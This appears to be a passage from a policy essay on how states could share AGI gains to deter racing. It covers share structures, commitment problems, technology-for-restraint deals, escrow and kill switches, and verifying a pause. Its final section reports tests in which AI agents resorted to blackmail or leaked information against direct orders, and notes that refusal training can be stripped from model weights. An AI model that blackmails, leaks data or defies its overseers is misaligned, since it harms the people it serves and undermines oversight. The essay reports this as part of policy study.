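Anthropic's share structure separates profit from control almost completely. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), written for investors before the flotation, sets out several classes of stock. The founders jointly hold a single share that has 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board and also has no claim on profits. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026), but their shares have no general vote. The public can buy ordinary shares, which carry the other 49.9% of the general vote, but that vote elects only three of the seven directors. A foreign government that bought all the ordinary shares still could not outvote the founders.

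Anthropic adopted this structure partly to stop investors from putting profit ahead of safety, which is a good reason to keep it. But it also means a state that buys a stake gets very little say in how the company builds AGI or who may use it.

People who discuss what to offer an abstaining state distinguish benefit-sharing from power-sharing. Benefit-sharing gives other states gains that leave the balance of power unchanged, such as medicines, dividends or access to a model that the supplier can switch off. Power-sharing gives them gains or control rights that alter the balance, such as a veto over deployment, advanced defence systems or the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it independently).

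Money can belong to either category, depending on the amount. A share large enough for a state's living standards can be far too small for its security. In the running example, the leader's income is now three times the laggard's. If the laggard accepts 0.6% of the gain, its income rises to 158, but the leader's rises to over 10,000, about 64 times as much. The laggard would need 25% of the gain to keep the ratio at three to one.

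No share is large enough if the laggard fears domination itself. The next table shows what a laggard would need from a builder that is certain to succeed, assuming the laggard has a γ of 2, considers domination as bad as losing half its income, and believes racing would protect it completely.

| Chance of domination after the deal | Share of the gain needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | Even the whole gain is too little |
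| 80% | 9.0% |
| 50% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 0.25% |

If domination were otherwise certain, even the whole gain would be too little for this state, but a veto or defence system that halved the chance of domination would make 1.5% of the gain enough. Power-sharing is correspondingly harder for the leader to accept. A veto that really protected the laggard would also let it delay the project or bargain for more, and a leader that wants AGI for dominance would have to give up that dominance. Forethought's proposal subjects the US to a veto only on major decisions and allows it a majority on everything else. The leader also might not respect a veto once it had AGI.

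### When the danger is shared

Fire insurance works because the houses in a city rarely all burn down on the same night, so the owners whose houses survive can pay for the few that don't. States can pool the risk of losing the race in the same way, because the winner could pay the losers. This doesn't work for a catastrophe that ruins everyone, because there would be no gains to share.

If AGI is equally dangerous whoever builds it, the danger hardly affects the share that a laggard maximizing expected value needs to step aside, because it lowers the value of both a 10% share and a 10% chance of winning. The laggard would accept a smaller share if the deal made AGI safer. Suppose a race would carry a 20% risk of leaving everyone with no income, and a single builder working without pressure would cut this to 10%. The laggard would then accept 8.8% instead of 10%.

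If a state could have universal restraint instead, it would compare the deal with a world without AGI, so the full risk from AGI would count against the deal. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of reducing the state's income from 100 to 10. With a γ of 2, no finite share of the gains in the other 90% of cases would make up for this risk. Bostrom and colleagues' girl in Azerbaijan might also prefer not to take the risk at all.

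Shares could even increase the danger. A state that owns 10% of an AGI project earns nothing until the project succeeds, so it has a reason to want AGI sooner. If many governments held such shares, fewer would have a reason to slow down a builder that was neglecting safety.

### Can the claims add up to more than the whole?

If each state asked for a share equal to its true chance of winning, the claims could never add up to more than 100%. States with very small chances would no longer make large claims. When states asked for fixed sums, 150 of them with a one-in-a-million chance each could demand 150 million between them. If they asked for shares instead, they would together ask for 0.015% of the gain.

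But states judge their own chances, and they may be overconfident. If one thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, another thinks it has a 50% chance, and both go by expected value, they will together demand 130% of the gain. Risk aversion leaves much more room for overconfidence. If winning raises income from 1 to 100 and utility is logarithmic, the same two states would demand 39% and 9%. Even if both believed they had an 85% chance, their demands would add up to just under 100%.

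States can also claim a share for reasons unrelated to their chances of winning. Populous countries may want the gains divided by population, and small countries may want them divided by country, which is why Forethought divides its 10% both ways. A country whose machines or chips are indispensable can ask for almost everything the project would lose without them. If three countries are each indispensable, their demands can add up to nearly three times the surplus.

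Claims to status are even harder to reconcile. Forethought gives the US 52% because it doubts that Washington would join without a majority. If China demanded equal standing with the US, and therefore its own 52%, their stakes would total 104%. They could settle on equal minority stakes, with other countries holding the rest, but then neither government could tell its public that it was in charge.

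### What universal restraint leaves to share

If nobody builds AGI, a share of its gains pays nothing. Shares in existing AI companies would be worse compensation, because their prices depend on hopes of future progress. State funds with large stakes in AI, such as GIC and MGX, have a financial reason to oppose an agreement to stop, because it would probably lower the value of their investments.

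States can still agree on how they would divide the gains if they later lifted the restraint. A claim to 10% of a gain of 9,900 has an expected value of 990 if AGI arrives now. If it arrives after ten years and the state discounts future income by 5% a year, the claim is worth about 608 today. If there is also only an even chance that the restraint will ever end, the claim is worth about 304. It pays nothing while the restraint lasts, so a government that needs to show its citizens a benefit within a few years would have to find one elsewhere.

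A deferred claim may be more useful as protection than as income. During a long pause, a laggard might worry that its 10% chance of winning would fall to 5% by the time development resumed. A leader might worry that the laggard was using the pause to catch up. Fixed shares would protect both against these changes. They would also reduce the temptation to prepare secretly for a sprint at the end, provided that a state that broke the agreement lost its share.

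States could agree on percentages early and define the gains later, once they know what AGI can do. If they put off deciding the shares until AGI is closer, as governments did with payments for seabed mining, they would know more about who was likely to win, and the favourite would have less reason to share.

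## Would the promised payment or share be honoured?

A state that promises a share of the AGI gains can't deliver it until AGI arrives, and by then the state may be too powerful for anyone to enforce the promise. The laggard can also break its promise to stay out of the race. If it is paid today, it can spend the money on chips and start again.

In a commitment problem, both sides want a deal, but one side will later have a reason to break it and nobody can stop that side from doing so. Fearon treats this as one of two main reasons states fight wars when a settlement would have left both better off. The other is that states hide their strength and resolve to get better terms. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) cite Robert Powell's 2006 analysis of how a coming shift in power can cause war even when neither side is hiding anything. A declining state expects its rival to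 demand more later, whatever the rival promises now, so it may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning.

Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for regular shipments of fuel oil and two power reactors, due in about 2003. The reactors fell years behind schedule, and North Korea worked secretly on enriching uranium. After the deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea restarted its old reactor, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in 2006, tested a bomb.

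### How much trust does a deal need?

In the earlier single-builder deal, the laggard accepted a promise of 1,650 if the leader won, assuming the leader would certainly pay. If the laggard thinks there is only an even chance of payment, it will ask for 3,300. But a leader that fully intends to pay would promise at most about 1,980, even counting what it saves by not racing. So even an honest leader can't get a deal unless the laggard is at least 83% confident of payment.

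Risk-averse states need much less trust. With logarithmic utility, the laggard wants 1.2% of the gain if it is sure of payment and 3.7% if it thinks there is an even chance of payment. The leader would give up as much as 46%, so the laggard needs to be only about 20% confident that it will be paid. With a γ of 2, 17% confidence is enough. These figures assume that a cheated laggard keeps its income of 100. If the leader might also dominate it, the laggard would need more confidence.

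*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing exercises, also identifies trust as a central difficulty in agreements to share the benefits of AI. One of its examples is a Chinese promise to let Western states build their own transformative AI even if China developed it first. Western governments would need very robust technical and institutional safeguards before they could rely on such a promise.

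### Paying in older technology

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose that the leader pay with technology instead of money. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. In their model, two states accumulate AI discoveries, and the leader starts some number of discoveries ahead. Each round has four steps:

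1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states equally.
3. If a discovery takes a state past an unknown threshold, that state has AGI (Stafford and Trager call it "transformative AI") and the race ends.
4. Otherwise, the state with more discoveries can give some of them to the other.

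Every discovery yields a benefit in each later round. A state gets the whole benefit if only it has the discovery, and half if both states have it. The state that reaches AGI first receives a further gain in every round from then on, and the other suffers a loss in each.

Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final discovery, which brings AGI. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, both return to racing permanently.

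If the laggard leaves the race in return for the leader's tested technology, the leader is certain to reach AGI first and no longer has to worry about accidents in the laggard's laboratories. The laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. If the leader stops sharing after ten years, the laggard can punish it by rejoining the race, no further behind than when it signed the deal.

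Stafford and Trager give a numerical case in which the deal works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each round, and one discovery in ten brings AGI, so under the deal AGI takes 25 rounds on average. Each ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 a round, and the winner of the race gains 1 a round. The table shows what happens when the loser loses 4 a round and when it loses only 1.

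| Gap in discoveries | Losing costs 4 a round | Losing costs 1 a round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The laggard prefers to race | The leader refuses to share |
| 2 | Both keep the deal | The leader refuses to share |
| 3 or more | The leader refuses to share | The leader refuses to share |

In the middle column, a laggard one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, and a leader three ahead is safe enough to keep its technology to itself. When losing costs only 1, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader doesn't fear a race enough to offer the deal. Higher stakes can therefore make a deal possible by giving the leader more to fear.

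But higher stakes also make racing more attractive to the laggard, so it accepts the deal only if it is further behind. In the model, the laggard always accepts once the gap is large enough, because its chance of catching up shrinks towards zero while the prize stays finite. If it thought the prize was infinite, any chance of catching up would be enough to keep it racing.

The deal also avoids the question of whether a victorious leader would pay, because the laggard receives everything before AGI arrives. The laggard still suffers the full loss afterwards. Shared technology can compensate it for a small chance of winning, but can't give it a secure place in a world where only the leader has AGI.

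### Why cash payments can unravel

If the leader pays in cash, it keeps all its discoveries and the gap grows. Suppose the laggard would give up without payment once it was five discoveries behind. The leader would then stop paying at five. When the gap is four, the laggard knows the payments are about to end, so it prefers to race while it still has a chance. The leader expects this, so it doesn't pay at four either. The same reasoning applies at every smaller gap, so the states never make the deal.

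How serious this is depends on the speed of research. If the leader has a 40% chance of a discovery in each round, the last stage of payments lasts two and a half rounds on average. If the chance is 5%, it lasts twenty, which may be long enough to keep the laggard out. Stafford and Trager find that when ordinary discoveries come quickly but AGI is still far off, sharing technology works where cash fails. A single large payment at the start does no better, because the laggard can take it and race anyway.

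In other cases, only cash works. One likely reason is that the leader gives up more by sharing technology. In the numerical example, it permanently loses 0.45 a round for each discovery it shares, whereas it can set a cash payment at the minimum needed. Stafford and Trager also mention letting the laggard subscribe to AI systems without learning how they work. This resembles cash because the laggard's own knowledge falls further behind.

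Neither state needs perfect information for the deal to hold. In one version of the model, the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, and the deal still holds if secret research is risky or AGI is far enough away. In another, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands one over on fixed dates. That arrangement can collapse by accident, because if a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing to share, the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

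Stafford and Trager label their draft preliminary, and the result about middle-sized gaps rests partly on numerical searches. More seriously, AI may not divide neatly into a safe part to share and a dangerous part to hold back. In the model, the shared discoveries bring the laggard steadily closer to AGI, although never level with the leader. A government that worried about theft or accidents might not want a rival two steps from AGI.

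### Was the Non-Proliferation Treaty this kind of bargain?

Stafford and Trager's main historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that didn't have it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, and several could have built a bomb within a few years. The superpowers revised the text, and the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968. Article IV commits members to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses.

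Dane Swango argued in 2014 that the treaty did not trade technology for restraint. In his view, the United States had not committed itself to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons, and it was willing to share civilian technology with some states that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the other states could not have been persuaded to join without the promise of help. They quote Swango's remark that these states wanted something in exchange for joining.

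Both accounts can be true, since one describes what the Americans intended and the other what everyone else demanded. But the model also requires the leader to withhold technology from states that don't abstain, because technology they can get anyway gives them no reason to abstain. Swango's objection on that point is strong for 1968 but weaker for the years after India's 1974 nuclear test, when most major suppliers began to insist that recipients join non-proliferation agreements.

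The results are also mixed. About 40 states could build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so, but many of the others have had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. Some studies Stafford and Trager cite find that states receiving civilian nuclear help became more likely to seek weapons. One of these studies also finds that states that signed the treaty became less likely to start a weapons programme.

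Stafford and Trager think civilian help was important in persuading Ukraine to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory. Under agreements made in 1994, Ukraine sent the warheads to Russia in stages while Russia supplied fuel for Ukrainian power stations. Russia also promised to respect Ukraine's borders. The fuel arrived, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine could have stopped shipping warheads if the fuel hadn't come, but it had no warheads left to withhold when Russia broke its promise about the borders.

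### A promise from a state that nobody can punish

A leader with a decisive strategic advantage would be in an even stronger position than Russia was. Patell and Guest ask how the United States, with such an advantage, could convince other countries that it wouldn't threaten their survival. Their analysis also applies to a promise to pay.

The usual penalties for breaking a promise would deter a dominant state less. States keep promises partly because they will need each other's cooperation later, and a dominant state may not need it. Financial penalties that look large today might also be trivial to an economy that AGI had transformed. Intentions can change too, since a sincere president can't speak for a successor, and overwhelming power might change the president's own views.

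Spending money now doesn't prove a state's good faith. Patell and Guest show that an aggressive state would spend just as much, because it has even more to gain from keeping its rivals calm until it is ready. A penalty could work if it fell only on a state that broke its word and outweighed what the state would gain by doing so.

The leader may gain little by simply refusing to pay. With logarithmic utility, the laggard's 1.2% share is worth about 115. A leader with an income of 10,200 would feel that loss about as much as losing 3.4 from its present income of 300. Its own courts, its reputation or a little goodwill might be enough to make it pay. A laggard judging by expected value wants 1,650, almost a sixth of the leader's income, so the leader would be more tempted to refuse.

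A leader that wants dominance for its own sake is much harder to deter. Patell and Guest think it would be difficult to make a credible promise if rivals were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it against them. They think rivals are more likely to doubt both, and even to doubt that such an advantage is possible. Rivals may also expect any advantage to be temporary. Partial reassurance could then be enough to prevent a war. It might also be enough to make a promised payment acceptable, since a risk-averse laggard needs little trust.

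### Safeguards

The table lists the main proposals for making payments and shares more secure.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Staged steps | One side collecting everything and then leaving | Steps so small that stopping early gains little |
| Escrow (a third party holds assets that the leader forfeits if it cheats) | The leader refusing to pay after it wins | Assets worth more than the payment, out of the leader's reach |
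| Retained capacity to restart | The leader cutting off payments before AGI arrives | Engineers and chips under inspection, and a gap that doesn't grow |
| Data centres spread across members | One government taking over the whole project | Hosts that can resist pressure, and too few chips at home to continue alone |
| Shared shutdown rights | A member using the project against the others | Switches that its host can't disable, and early warning |
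| Divided model weights | One member running or copying the model by itself | Protection for the weights while the model is in use |

Carrying out the deal in stages works while each side still has something the other wants, so it doesn't help if AGI gives the leader a decisive advantage all at once.

To guarantee a payment of 1,650 through escrow, the leader would have to deposit at least that much, but its present income is only 300. It could deposit 115, though that is more than a third of its income. If the leader gets its deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until then to break the agreement. It might also use its new power to take the deposit by force.

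Patell and Guest suggest using chips as the deposit. The United States could keep some of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The chips would also become more valuable as AGI did. If the leader's gain of 9,900 were proportional to its computing power, keeping slightly more than a sixth of that power abroad would put more than 1,650 at risk. The host should be a third country, since a laggard that seized the chips could use them to race. The deposit would stop deterring the leader from breaking its promise once the leader could quickly build replacements.

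The last three safeguards in the table come from Forethought's plan for an international AGI project with nine founding members. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them.

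Six founders could therefore unlock the model without the United States, which would itself need five others to unlock it. This protects against an American takeover, but only while the weights stay locked. The project has to decrypt the model in a data centre to use it, and a government that seized the data centre might be able to copy the model. The switches also add the risk that a founder could threaten to use one in an unrelated dispute. Shutting down the computers would not eliminate any weapons that the AI had already helped to design.

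The nine founders are the United States and eight of its partners. China, as an outsider in good standing, would have a little equity but no switch and no part of the weights. The best-protected states would thus be those least likely to build a rival AGI. The United States would find it much harder to give China the same rights as the founders, but without those rights China would have to rely mostly on American goodwill.

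Automatic penalties can be similarly unbalanced. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, any participant could report a serious breach, and UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure against Iran in 2025. The United States faced no comparable penalty when it left the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Patell and Guest suggest penalties that would disable some of a dominant state's computers or weapons if it attacked first, but they consider this speculative and far outside current policy.

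### The threat to restart can wear out

Under universal restraint, the main worry is that a party will secretly resume development. Gan studies how long the threat to restart can prevent this. In the model's main example, two countries pause while one is six months behind the other. The trailing country would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated on the first day, but only 5.7 months if it waited two years, because computing power would have grown in the meantime.

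Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, but if inspectors catch it in time, the other resumes racing and both get 1. A 32% chance of being caught in time is therefore enough to deter cheating. As the time left to respond shrinks, inspectors have to find cheating faster, which costs more. After about 19 months, the inspections cost more than the countries gain from the pause. Halving the cost of inspections extends this to 32 months, while doubling the cost makes the agreement impossible from the start.

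Gan's payoffs are illustrative, so the 19 months isn't a forecast. The more important result is that inspections that are good enough when a pause begins may be too slow two years later. Gan applies this test to a proposal for a five-year pause. In the model, the catch-up time would not shrink if the pause also stopped the growth of computing power, but governments would then have to restrict chips that people want for other uses.

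With a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheated would succeed about two thirds of the time. A government that feared for its survival might not accept that risk, even if cheating gave its rival no advantage on average.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more optimistic about enforcement because it treats the race as an assurance game in which even limited trust would be enough for rational states to hold back. This reasoning doesn't help a laggard in a single-builder deal, where the leader has already gone ahead and the laggard is waiting for its money.

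### Could AI systems enforce the agreement?

Maas and Olasunkanmi, in *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), propose that governments use AI agents that obey orders unless doing so would breach a chosen treaty. If such agents ran the leader's treasury, they would refuse an order to withhold the laggard's share. Maas and Olasunkanmi think this could make promises to share the benefits of AI nearly irrevocable. It could also reduce the need for intrusive inspections, because the limits would be built into the technology.

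The laggard would still need to know that the leader had no other way to move the money, such as human officials or a second set of agents without the restriction. Patell and Guest point out that anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse certain requests. The restriction would also have to carry over when AI systems helped build their successors. To rule out secret systems, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power inside the leader's territory, which would bring back much of the intrusion the proposal is meant to avoid.

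Present methods cannot reliably make an AI agent follow a treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe tests in which leading AI agents resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information, often against direct orders. A treaty can also be ambiguous. Forethought's draft promises outsiders a "fair share" of newly valuable resources, and an AI agent would have to decide what that meant. If the two governments made the agent's interpretation impossible to change, they could not correct it if it was wrong.

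*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems able to make credible commitments can also enable extortion and brinkmanship. For example, a state that could bind its AI to pay a rival could also extort that rival by binding the AI to attack unless the rival paid.
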